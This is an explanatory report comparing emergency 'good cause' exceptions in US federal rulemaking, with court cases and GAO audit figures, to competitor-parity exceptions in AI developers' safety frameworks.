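# Emergency and competitor exceptions to mandatory waiting periods, in US rulemaking and AI safety frameworks

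## What is a mandatory delay, and what does an exception to it do?

A mandatory delay is a required wait before a decision takes effect or before someone may act. Legislatures impose such waits on government agencies, and some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) impose them on themselves. The rules that set these waits usually let the decision-maker skip them in an emergency, and some AI developers have added an exception for when a rival releases a riskier system. How much these exceptions weaken the requirement depends on their wording and how often decision-makers use them.

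The Missouri River flood of March 2019 is a simple case. On March 14, the Kansas City office of the US Army Corps of Engineers told the Coast Guard that water was nearing the tops of the levees, and asked it to close the river because passing vessels could damage them. The next day, the Plattsmouth Fire Department reported a levee break and asked for a longer closure. The Coast Guard officer in charge signed a regulation that day. The regulation, *Safety Zone; Missouri River, Mile Markers 450-625* (2019), barred vessels from entering the river between St. Joseph, Missouri, and Omaha, Nebraska, without permission, until April 1 or until the officer cancelled the closure.

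A US agency normally cannot make a regulation in a day. For example, on December 17, 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to approve a Massachusetts plan for carpool lanes. Several people wrote in support, and one asked whether the plan required the state to build the lanes or only to study them. The agency answered the question and made the rule effective on April 19, 2019. The process took 123 days, even though the agency received no adverse comments.

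The river closure was published on March 20. Even if the Coast Guard had skipped public comment and kept only the standard 30 days between publication and effect, the closure would have begun on April 19, more than two weeks after its planned end.

### How a US regulation is made, and what the waiting is for

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the ordinary procedure, called notice and comment. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and the substance of its proposal. Anyone may then send comments, and the agency may also hold public meetings. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final regulation with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The regulation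 normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. For a major rule, meaning one with large economic effects (typically $100 million a year or more), the wait is 60 days from publication or from the day Congress receives the rule, whichever is later.

These periods serve different purposes. The 30 days give people a reasonable time to adjust their behavior, according to court rulings cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. The comment period lets people raise objections and give the agency facts it lacks. GAO lists better rules, fair treatment of the people affected, and political accountability among the benefits that courts and others have seen in it. The 60 days give Congress time to review the rule and decide whether to reject it by joint resolution.

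The length of a waiting period is set before anyone knows which cases it will cover, and the harm done by waiting varies widely. A four-month wait did Massachusetts drivers little harm, but on the Missouri a levee could have been destroyed by a delay of a few days. Without an exception, an official facing that kind of emergency must either obey the rule and let the harm happen or break the rule. If officials break rules whenever it seems sensible, the rules hardly constrain them, so nearly every waiting period has an exception. The problem is that the exception remains available when there is no emergency.

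In US rulemaking the main exception is "good cause". An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and it must publish that finding with brief reasons. It may also shorten the waits after publication for good cause. Agencies often act through an interim final rule, which takes effect first and usually invites comments afterwards. When an agency expects no opposition, it may instead issue a direct final rule. This sets an effective date, but the agency must withdraw the rule before that date if it receives an adverse comment, so the public can still object before the rule is in force.

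### The parts of an exception

Every exception to a mandatory delay has five parts: what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, which requirement it lifts, for how long, and what check follows. Its drafters may leave some of these unspecified.

On the Missouri, water near the tops of the levees triggered the exception. Anyone on the bank could see it, and two outside bodies had reported it. The Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer who would otherwise have had to wait, decided whether to use the exception. This arrangement is so common in exceptions of this kind that it is easy to overlook. The exception removed both the comment procedure and the 30-day wait, and the Coast Guard gave separate reasons for each. It still had to publish the rule and explain it. Mariners also still had some warning, because the Coast Guard provided for radio broadcasts and notices to mariners,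 and the shipping representatives it consulted indicated that many companies had already arranged to avoid the area.

The closure was to last 17 days at most, and the officer could shrink the closed stretch as the water fell. But an end date can be extended. In June of the same year, the Coast Guard's *Safety Zone; Upper Mississippi River, Miles 109.9 to 647.8* (2019) extended another temporary flood closure because conditions were getting worse. That was probably the right decision, but it shows that how long an exception lasts also depends on who may renew it and what they must show to do so.

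The weakest safeguard was review after the fact. The Coast Guard did not invite comments on the closure, before or after. Someone who objected could have asked a court to review the finding of good cause, but the closure lasted 17 days and few lawsuits finish that quickly. A later rule closed Missouri River miles 27 to 366 for even less time, from July 5 to July 10, 2024, and the Federal Register (2024) did not publish it until the last day.

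The weak check hardly matters for a few days on a flooded river, because the trigger was plain and the measure was narrow and brief, which left little for a reviewer to correct. If a permanent regulation resting on a vague claim of urgency had the same weak check, there would be much to correct and nobody able to correct it. The five parts have to be read together, because a strict one can make up for a loose one.

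### Safety frameworks and the rival's release

AI developers impose a different kind of wait through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which safeguards a developer requires at each level of dangerous capability. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with first proposing such policies. The AI company Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

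AI safety frameworks are largely rules that a company writes for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary. Law has begun to cover the same subjects. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

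OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy produces a delay. The company tracks its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI put a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected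 systems without a person guiding each step.

The same framework contains an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first confirming that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, assessing that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keeping its safeguards "at a level more protective". This wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

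This is a competitor-parity exception, which lets a party relax its own requirements because a rival follows weaker ones. The Coast Guard used an urgency exception, which lifts a mandatory delay when waiting would itself do harm. The danger on the river grew with each day spent on procedure. A developer that holds back a model while a rival releases a similar one may do no harm by waiting. It objects that waiting alone loses it customers and influence, or that it is pointless because the danger has reached the world anyway.

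Showing that safeguards are costly takes different evidence from showing that they are pointless. A company can show the cost from its own sales figures, but those figures are not evidence about safety. To show that its safeguards have become pointless, it would have to show that they now prevent very little, given what the rival has already released.

Some arguments for a competitor exception are also claims of urgency. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. On that view, waiting itself does harm. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The claim is also much harder to check than the flood emergency, where the Army Corps could measure the water against the levee, because nobody can measure how safe the world would have been if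 one company had not paused. Unlike a flood, a rival's model may stay on the market for years, so an exception based on it has no natural end.

### Changing the rule and holding back the model

The wait before a rule or policy may change is easy to confuse with a different delay, holding back a model until its safeguards are ready.

Notice and comment makes an agency wait before it can create, amend or repeal a regulation, and the last part of the wait is a fixed number of days. AI developers sometimes give advance notice too. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* describes changes to Anthropic's usage policy, the rules for customers, which the company announced before their start date of November 12, 2026. Anthropic's safety framework has no such notice period, so the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

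A developer that holds back a model is waiting for a condition to be met, so the delay has no set length. The plainest statement of this is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 but continues the practice. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) and improve its alignment with human values. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as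 a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The two accounts differ on whether Anthropic is delaying training or release, and a framework can require safeguards before either.

The episode also gives some idea of how far a company could fall behind if it waits alone. The postponement is at least six weeks, which Amodei, in Mathur's account, called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

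Competitor clauses mainly affect when a developer must hold back a model. They lower the safeguards that the developer must have ready, or free it from a promise to wait for them. They would also affect the wait before a policy change if a developer adopted a notice period for amending its framework. Suppose a company had promised 30 days' public notice before weakening any safeguard, and a rival released a dangerous model on the second day. The company would want to shorten the remaining 28 days, and somebody would have to decide whether the rival's release justified doing so.

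A developer that can amend its safety framework without a notice period has little need for an exception, because it can rewrite the requirement instead.

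## When may a US agency skip the wait, and what do courts accept as urgent?

A US agency may skip the wait only if it can show that its case fits an exception Congress wrote into the Administrative Procedure Act. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to review whether the exception applies. The Act does not define "good cause", one of these exceptions, so judges have worked out most of its meaning in individual lawsuits.

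### The three grounds

The D.C. Circuit explained the three grounds in full in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). This federal appeals court in Washington hears many of the challenges to national regulations.

Notice and comment is impracticable when the agency must act before the procedure could finish. The court's examples include a safety investigation showing that a new safety rule must take effect immediately. The Congressional Research Service recounts that, after seven helicopter accidents in one year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed special operating rules on air tours without taking comments first. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, accepted this kind of argument for the FAA's rules.

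The procedure is unnecessary when a rule is routine, has little effect, and matters little to the industry or the public. According to GAO, agencies use this ground for technical corrections and for rules whose content Congress has already fixed. For example, if a statute sets a fee at $50, the agency cannot charge $40, whatever comments it receives.

The third ground, that the procedure would be contrary to the public interest, applies when following the ordinary steps would do harm. A price freeze is the standard example. If the government proposed one and took comments for two months, companies would raise their prices in the meantime. Courts accepted this reasoning in several disputes over price controls.

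Agencies interpret the grounds for skipping notice and comment more loosely than the D.C. Circuit does. GAO found that they often cite several grounds at once without clearly distinguishing them, and that they use "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies in general. The court reserves that ground for the rare case in which publishing a proposal and waiting for comments would defeat the rule's purpose, for instance because people could use the warning to evade the rule.

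### The three waits

An agency that finds good cause can skip the comment period, the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, and the 60-day wait for a major rule. The Congressional Review Act, which sets the 60-day wait, lets an agency waive it on the same three grounds.

An agency may have good cause to skip one waiting period but not another. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the Secretary of Agriculture limited how many navel oranges growers could sell each week. He acted on the advice of a committee that met in public and kept revising its forecasts, sometimes during the week in question. The Ninth Circuit agreed that he had good cause not to publish each limit 30 days ahead, because nobody could forecast the market that early. However, it found that he lacked good cause to skip public comment, because he could have announced the meetings and taken comments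 every week.

Some courts also demand a stronger reason for skipping comment than for skipping the 30-day wait. For the 30-day wait, the D.C. Circuit weighs the need for immediate action against fairness to people who need time to prepare. Other courts treat the two as a single question, which makes it easier for an agency to skip both with one argument.

### Interim final rules and direct final rules

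An agency publishes an interim final rule in full, with its finding of good cause, and the rule usually binds people at once. The agency typically promises to answer significant comments, and later issues a final rule with any changes it thinks necessary. Although the rule is called interim, it counts as a final agency action, so people can challenge it in court immediately, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains.

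The D.C. Circuit's *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014) concerned a rule of this kind. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that pays companies by the minute to caption telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Sorenson gave away its captioned phones with the captions switched on. The FCC feared that people who did not need captions were using up the fund's money. On January 25, 2013, without taking comments, it ordered companies to supply phones with the captions switched off. It also required new users who had paid less than $75 for their phone to have a professional certify their hearing loss.

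The FCC then took comments and on August 26 issued a final version, which dropped the professional certificate and instead made $75 the minimum price for most phones. By then the interim version had bound companies for seven months, and the FCC had refused to pay Sorenson for captioning because the company did not comply with it.

Agencies use direct final rules for routine or uncontroversial matters. An agency must withdraw such a rule if it receives an adverse comment in time; otherwise it confirms the rule, which then takes effect. The agency often publishes an ordinary proposal on the same day, presumably to have one ready if it has to withdraw the rule. After a withdrawal, it may go through the ordinary procedure or drop the rule. The Food and Drug Administration used this method for a rule on partially hydrogenated oils in food.

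The public therefore has much more power over a direct final rule than over an interim final rule, where objections arrive after people have started to comply.

### Exceptions that do not depend on urgency

Agencies can also skip comment without claiming good cause. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts some categories of rules, including those on military and foreign affairs, agency personnel, and public loans, grants, benefits and contracts. It also exempts statements of policy, interpretations of existing law, and an agency's rules for its own procedure. An agency using one of these exceptions has to show only that its rule fits the category, so it can skip comment even when nothing is urgent.

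In other cases, Congress orders or allows an agency to move faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it told the Small Business Administration to make rules for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to businesses, without following the usual notice requirements. Because Congress had already judged the matter urgent, the agency did not need to prove it. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy use direct final rules for some energy and water standards. GAO found that agencies sometimes cite both a statute of this kind and an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act.

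The good cause exception needs outside review the most, because the agency that wants to skip the wait also decides whether the situation is urgent enough.

### The truck engine case

*Mack Trucks* shows how a court tests that decision. In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required makers of heavy diesel engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95 percent by 2010. Most makers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical to turn nitrogen oxide into nitrogen and water. Navistar chose a different technology, and its engines missed the limit. It kept selling them legally by using emission credits it had saved. In October 2011, it told the EPA that its credits would run out sometime in 2012.

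The EPA estimated that Navistar might have as little as three to four months left. On January 31, 2012, it issued an interim final rule that let companies sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams of nitrogen oxide per horsepower-hour, two and a half times the limit of 0.20, if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. Any manufacturer could use the rule, but the EPA discussed only Navistar's situation. Mack, Volvo and other competitors, who had paid to meet the limit, asked the agency to suspend the rule and sued when it refused.

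The EPA gave four reasons for skipping comment: Navistar might be unable to sell a complete line of engines, the rule amended only limited provisions, it would last a limited time, and it posed no risk to the public interest. The court held that these reasons met none of the three grounds.

On impracticability, the judges found no threat to the environment, safety or national security, only to Navistar's profits. The EPA argued that the company's employees, customers and suppliers would suffer too, but the court replied that this is true of any manufacturer whose product fails to meet a standard. It also stressed that Navistar had chosen the technology that put it in this position. If this kind of hardship were enough, an agency would have good cause whenever a regulated company made a poor business decision.

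The court also rejected the EPA's claim that comment was unnecessary. The agency argued that it had only put numbers into an existing formula. The court answered that the EPA had first decided that penalties were justified at all, which was neither routine nor minor, and that the competitors plainly cared about it. The court did not accept the rule's short life as a reason to skip comment either. Any agency can call a rule temporary, so if that were enough, agencies could skip comment whenever they had a plausible reason, urgent or not.

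The EPA misapplied the public interest exception. The Act lets an agency skip the comment period if holding it would harm the public, but the EPA argued that letting Navistar sell engines before a comment period ended would do the public no harm. That reading would let agencies skip comment whenever skipping it seemed safe, which reverses the presumption that the public benefits from the procedure.

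The emergency also came later than the EPA had estimated. At the time of the hearing in May 2012, seven months after its warning, Navistar was still using its credits.

The court vacated (cancelled) the rule on June 12, 2012, but this did not restore the waiting period the competitors had lost. Although the court had agreed to hear the case quickly, the rule had already been in force for 133 days, and Navistar had used it to sell engines. The Massachusetts carpool rule went from proposal to effect in less time than that, even with a full comment period.

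The EPA issued a replacement rule after taking comments, but the D.C. Circuit vacated that too in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The old regulations allowed penalties only if meeting the standard would still take substantial work. Most manufacturers had already done the work, so the EPA changed the test to count past work, without telling the public that it was considering the change.

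### Whose harm counts, and how much proof an agency needs

Economic harm can be urgent if it is widespread enough. In *Mack Trucks*, the D.C. Circuit distinguished an earlier case in which a whole industry and its customers were in danger. The Congressional Research Service describes another case, from 1981, in which airlines could not agree on how to divide the landing and takeoff slots at Washington's National Airport, though they had always done so before. The FAA shortened the comment period, divided up the slots and made its rule effective immediately. The Eighth Circuit accepted this because travelers needed a settled schedule before the winter holidays.

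A single company's commercial loss is a much weaker reason to skip the wait, especially if the company knowingly took the risk. By this standard, an AI developer's complaint that it will lose customers by waiting would not count as urgent.

Courts are most willing to accept urgency when lives are at risk, and they then tolerate considerable uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit's *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004) concerned two Saudi pilots with American licenses. In January 2003, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued rules, without a prior comment period, requiring the FAA to automatically suspend the license of any pilot the TSA identifies as a security threat. The TSA argued that a comment period could delay action against dangerous pilots, and that the rules were needed to prevent "a possible imminent hazard".

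The pilots reasonably objected that the FAA could already revoke a license immediately if it thought safety required it, so it was not obvious what a delay would have prevented. The court answered that using the old power was optional, while the new rules made suspension automatic. It held that the fear of further attacks after September 11, 2001, was legitimate and gave the agencies good cause. The judges did not ask why the agencies, which issued the rules 16 months after the attacks, could not have taken comments first.

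*Sorenson* shows how much more proof a court wants when the danger is financial. The FCC had said that without its interim rule there "could be insufficient funds" to pay for captioning. According to a commissioner who partly dissented, the fund had $128 million for the year, had spent $70 million in six months, and faced bills of $108 million to $159 million for the rest of the year.

The D.C. Circuit called this a possible cause for concern but "hardly a crisis". The FCC had not shown when the money would run out, or whether that would happen before a comment period could end. It also had not shown why it couldn't borrow or temporarily collect more. The court did not rule out that a financial emergency could justify skipping comment. On the commissioner's figures, the remaining $58 million would have lasted about two to three months at an even rate of spending. The FCC might have had a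 respectable case if it had done this calculation and addressed the options of borrowing or temporarily collecting more.

An agency's expertise does not replace this evidence. The Congressional Research Service recounts that federal energy regulators once issued an interim rule requiring pipeline companies to give notice before building. The regulators predicted that companies would otherwise rush to build before the permanent rule was in place, and damage the environment. Courts had accepted the same argument for price freezes, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it here because the regulators offered only their own judgment that the rush would happen.

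### Deadlines and self-made emergencies

Congress often orders an agency to issue a regulation by a certain date, and the agency then says that it has no time for comments. Courts usually do not accept a deadline alone as a reason to skip them. Otherwise, an agency could avoid public comment by doing nothing until the last week and then declaring an emergency. Courts look for some further pressure that the agency did not create, and they do not count efficiency or the agency's convenience.

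The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the Office of Personnel Management postponed the enrollment period for a health benefits program after lawsuits and a major provider's losses threatened the program's finances. The D.C. Circuit accepted the postponement because the agency had not caused these problems and had no time for the full procedure.

Some courts are more lenient when the deadline is too short for the agency to take comments, or when the agency must issue interim rules to carry out a new law. If Congress prescribes a procedure and a deadline that leave no room for notice and comment, a court may also conclude that Congress meant to waive that requirement. These judgments depend heavily on the statute, and courts have disagreed even about the same one.

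A court may also reject an emergency that an agency created by its own delay. In February 2001, the Department of Energy postponed new energy efficiency standards without taking public comment. It said it wanted more time to consider them and their effective date was close. In 2004 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that any emergency was of the department's own making. The standards were simply due to take effect, as the law intended.

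Delay does not always defeat an agency's claim of urgency, however. In the D.C. Circuit's *Tri-County Telephone Association, Inc. v. FCC* (2021), a telephone company in Wyoming and Montana objected to emergency money for rebuilding networks in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Hurricanes Irma and Maria had struck in September 2017, and the FCC issued its order in May 2018. The company argued that the FCC could have acted sooner and that the danger from the next hurricane season was speculative.

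The court disagreed on both points. The FCC had released its first money within two weeks of Maria's landfall, and repairs then proved slower and more expensive than expected. Most people in the territories still lacked reliable service in May, so the emergency did not depend on another storm. The FCC also used the exception sparingly. It provided $64.2 million of new money without first taking public comment, but sent its long-term plan, worth $934 million over ten years, through the ordinary procedure.

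The Supreme Court faced the same question in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). On November 5, 2021, the Secretary of Health and Human Services issued an interim final rule requiring hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. Two lower courts blocked the rule. In January 2022, the Supreme Court let it take effect while the lawsuits continued.

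The majority accepted the Secretary's finding that acting before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths. It also ruled that two months was not too long to prepare a 73-page regulation.

Justice Alito, writing for four dissenting justices, thought the government's behavior disproved the urgency. Vaccines had been widely available for ten months. The President had announced the requirement on September 9, the rule appeared nearly two months later, and staff then had until December to begin complying. Alito argued that the agency needed to identify a particular harm that the comment period would cause, but had offered only a general claim that vaccination was important. He added that an agency that admits uncertainty about a changing pandemic has more reason to listen to the public.

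Both sides agreed that an agency must point to something specific, but they disagreed about whether a forecast for the coming winter was specific enough. The majority seems right about the harm, since infections during a comment period cannot be undone. Alito's timeline is a better objection to the agency's conduct before November. If the government knew in September that it wanted this rule, it could have published a short proposal then and taken comments for a few weeks while it wrote the rest. The majority did not discuss that option.

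### How much courts defer to the agency

Appeals courts agree that they should read the good cause exception narrowly and that the agency must prove it applies. They disagree about how much weight to give the agency's conclusion. Some judges decide for themselves whether good cause existed, while others ask only whether the agency's finding was "arbitrary and capricious", a test under which a court accepts a reasonable decision even if it would have decided differently.

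The disagreement is clearest in cases about the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act. Congress let the Attorney General decide how the Act applied to people convicted before it became law. He applied it to them immediately by interim rule, saying this would remove uncertainty and protect the public from offenders who failed to register. People later prosecuted for not registering challenged the rule. In 2016, the Congressional Research Service compared the results in seven appeals courts.

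| Appeals court | How it reviewed the finding | Did it accept good cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | Apparently afresh | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | Apparently afresh | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | Arbitrary and capricious | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit | Arbitrary and capricious | No |
| Third, Eighth and Ninth Circuits | Left the question open, because the finding failed even the lenient test | No |

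The courts in these cases disagreed about what kind of harm justifies skipping comment. The standard of review did not determine the outcome, since courts split under both the strict and the lenient approach.

The Eleventh Circuit thought the prospect of real harm from delay was enough to justify skipping comment, because some unregistered offenders might commit further crimes in the meantime. Courts that ruled the other way said the Attorney General had only restated the purpose of the Act. Delaying most safety rules does some harm, so if that were enough, agencies could skip comment on almost any of them. Congress had also accepted some delay when it left the decision to the Attorney General instead of settling it in the Act.

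The second view is more convincing as a general rule because it keeps the comment requirement meaningful. Under this view, an agency has to show why the next few months are more dangerous than usual, as it easily could if a river were rising, or why the harm is not one that Congress already accepted when it required the delay.

The D.C. Circuit settled in *Sorenson* that it decides for itself whether the facts amount to good cause, but defers to the agency's factual findings unless they are unreasonable. The court reasoned that no agency has special authority to interpret the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs all of them. So judges would normally accept an agency's estimate of how fast a disease will spread, but would decide for themselves whether that speed excuses the agency from taking comments.

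The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. Alito noted in *Biden v. Missouri* that the Court had never precisely defined what an agency must show, and the majority accepted the Secretary's finding without saying how much deference courts owe such a finding.

### New rulings, and repeal without comment

Two rulings in 2026 went against agencies that had skipped public comment, one under each of the last two presidents. In June, The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reported that Judge Leo Sorokin, of the federal trial court in Massachusetts, had struck down a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for specialized jobs. He ruled that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorized, and that the Department of Homeland Security should have given the public notice and taken comments. Another federal court had earlier upheld the fee.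 Sorokin's tax ruling would defeat the fee even if the department had given notice and taken comments, so the case adds little about what counts as urgent.

In August, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, granted a petition by several states against the Biden administration's standards for home cooking appliances, which the Department of Energy had issued as a direct final rule. The judges wrote that the administration had tried to dodge a public controversy over gas stoves. Direct final rules suit measures that nobody is likely to oppose, but people were already arguing loudly about this one. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the department use direct final rules for energy standards, so we can probably learn less from this case about good cause than about those rules.

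Notice-and-comment requirements also apply to repeals, so a new administration normally has to take comments before it removes its predecessor's regulations. It can rarely claim an emergency if the regulation has been in force for years. It is more likely to argue that comment is unnecessary, as President Trump did in a 2025 memorandum about regulations that conflict with Supreme Court rulings.

The argument has some merit. If a ruling leaves an agency no choice but to repeal a regulation, comments cannot change the result, just as they cannot change a fee that Congress has fixed. But a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation objects that the "unnecessary" ground covers only routine rules of little consequence, and that courts regularly reject an agency's unsupported claim that comments would not be useful.

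The objection is stronger in most cases, because a Supreme Court decision about one regulation seldom states which others an agency must repeal. The agency has to work that out, and people who rely on a regulation may have good arguments that it is still lawful, or that the agency could keep part of it. *Mack Trucks* also supports the objection. The EPA said it was only applying a formula, but the court looked at the earlier decision to apply the formula at all. In a repeal, the equivalent decision is that the regulation conflicts with the ruling.

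## How often do agencies invoke good cause, and is the habit growing?

US agencies skip advance public comment on roughly a third to a half of their regulations, in most periods for which researchers have counted rules of every kind. Good cause is the reason they give most often. The counts show no steady growth over the past three decades, only a sharp rise during the COVID-19 pandemic and a fall afterwards. Since 2025, however, the White House has encouraged agencies to use the exception for a different purpose, repealing existing regulations.

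### Three audits

GAO has published three audits of agencies' use of good cause, in 1998, 2012 and 2026. Each covered a different set of rules, so their results are easy to misread.

For the 1998 audit, GAO sampled 250 of the 4,658 final actions that agencies published in 1997. It estimated that 51 percent of the year's actions (plus or minus 7 percentage points) had no earlier proposal, and that agencies cited good cause for about 59 percent of those. Most of these actions were minor. For example, the Coast Guard set up a safety zone on the Columbia River for a fireworks display, and the immigration service added the Missouri Botanical Garden to a list of research institutions. But 11 of the year's 61 major rules (18 percent) also had no proposal.

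GAO found that agencies usually explained their good cause clearly, but that some said only that publishing a proposal first would delay a rule in the public interest.

The 2012 audit covered a longer period, from 2003 through 2010, when agencies issued 568 major rules and about 30,000 smaller ones. From a sample of 1,338 rules, GAO estimated that agencies issued about 35 percent of the major rules and 44 percent of the smaller ones without a proposal. They cited good cause for 77 percent of those major rules and 61 percent of those smaller ones. Multiplying the shares shows that agencies used good cause to skip a proposal for about 27 percent of all rules of each kind.

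GAO also read 123 of the major rules more closely, and 92 of them cited good cause. For 36 of the 92, the agency said a statutory deadline left too little time for comments. For 31, it said a law had already set the rule's content. Only 19 involved an emergency.

Much of agencies' use of good cause therefore results from Congress setting short deadlines or deciding the details itself. But courts usually require more than a deadline before they accept good cause.

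GAO's August 2026 audit covered only major rules that agencies had labeled interim final or direct final. GAO found 128 issued between January 20, 2013, and January 20, 2025, without an earlier proposal, 116 of them interim final and 12 direct final. Two analysts separately read the documents for each rule, and a third settled their disagreements. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71 percent. For almost all the others, they relied on a different exception in the Administrative Procedure Act or on another statute.

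### What the percentages measure

Agencies cited good cause for 71 percent of the major interim final rules that had no proposal, not 71 percent of all major rules. They published 1,177 major rules in those twelve years. The 128 rules in the audit are about 11 percent of that total, and the 82 that cited good cause are about 7 percent.

| Rules counted by GAO | Number | No earlier proposal | Good cause cited, among those with no proposal |
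|---|---|---|---|
| All final actions, 1997 | 4,658 | 51% | 59% |
| Smaller rules, 2003–2010 | About 30,000 | 44% | 61% |
| Major rules, 2003–2010 | 568 | 35% | 77% |
| Major rules, 2013 to January 2025 | 1,177 | 11%, counting only interim and direct final rules | 71% of the interim final rules |

The 35 percent and 11 percent figures for major rules also come from different counting methods, so they don't show that agencies cut their use of the shortcut. In 2012, GAO counted every rule issued without a proposal, whatever the agency called it, and found 109 different terms for such rules. Only 47 percent of the major ones were interim rules. The 2026 method would have missed most of the rest, including rules that agencies simply called "final".

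A rougher comparison suggests that major interim rules became less common, even with the pandemic included. If 35 percent of major rules had no proposal in 2003–2010, and 47 percent of those were interim rules, then about 16 percent of all major rules were interim rules without a proposal. The equivalent for 2013–2025 is 116 out of 1,177, or 10 percent. However, the earlier figure has a wide margin of error, and agencies may have changed how they label rules between the two periods.

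GAO also counted some direct final rules differently in 1998. The EPA often published a direct final rule and an ordinary proposal on the same day, and GAO counted those rules as having a proposal. The 12 direct final rules in the 2026 audit also came with same-day proposals, but GAO counted them as lacking a prior one. Both choices are defensible, since the proposal came out at the same time as the rule.

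The longer record does not show a steady rise either. In a study GAO cited in 1998, Juan Lavilla found that about a third of the regulations published in six months of 1987 had no prior proposal. The share was about half in 1997 and somewhat lower in 2003–2010. GAO warned that the 1987 and 1997 figures came from different methods. Among major rules, the share was higher in 2003–2010 than in 1997, but it rose and fell from year to year. GAO put it at 26 percent in 2008, 40 percent in 2009 and 28 percent in 2011.

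### The reasons agencies give

In 75 of the 82 interim final rules that cited good cause in the 2026 audit, agencies said that notice and comment would be contrary to the public interest. They called it impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13. The counts overlap because agencies gave at least two of these reasons in 52 of the rules.

Agencies gave several reasons for invoking good cause in a 2021 rule against surprise medical bills. Congress had made the new protections apply to insurance plan years beginning on or after January 1, 2022. The agencies admitted that they might have finished the ordinary rulemaking procedure by then, but said that the businesses covered by the rule would have had too little time to prepare. They also said that patients might put off care for fear of a surprise bill.

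GAO found the "unnecessary" ground in about half of the major rules that cited good cause in 2003–2010, compared with 16 percent in its later audit. The rules' labels probably explain this difference too. An agency that thinks comments are pointless can issue a plain final rule, so it has little reason to issue an interim final rule, which normally invites them.

GAO did not judge in any of the three audits whether the agencies were right to claim good cause. The figures show how often agencies claimed good cause to skip the wait, and a court might have rejected some of those claims.

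### The pandemic rise and fall

Before the pandemic, agencies issued three to ten of the rules in the 2026 audit each year. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. From 2023, the number returned to about its earlier range.

GAO classified 55 of the rules as responses to COVID-19, and 41 of those cited good cause. The Small Business Administration issued 30 of the 55 for the Paycheck Protection Program, for which Congress had already waived the notice requirement. The agency relied on that waiver alone for 14 rules and also claimed good cause for the other 16. Without the 55 pandemic rules, the audit would contain 73 rules over twelve years, or about six a year.

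Agencies' use of good cause for major rules fell by almost half in 2021, even though the public health emergency declared in January 2020 lasted until May 2023. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that each emergency permanently widens an exception because officials get used to the shortcut, as people who worry about emergency powers often argue.

By 2024, good cause claims had almost disappeared from GAO's audit. Of the nine rules GAO listed for that year, seven were direct final rules setting energy standards, including the one for cooking appliances that the Fifth Circuit later ruled on. The other two were interim final rules, and only one of those cited good cause.

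The narrow scope of the pandemic exceptions may have helped. Congress's waiver covered only one loan program, so other agencies could not use it. A claim of good cause covers only the rule that contains it, so an agency has to make the claim again for the next rule it wants to exempt.

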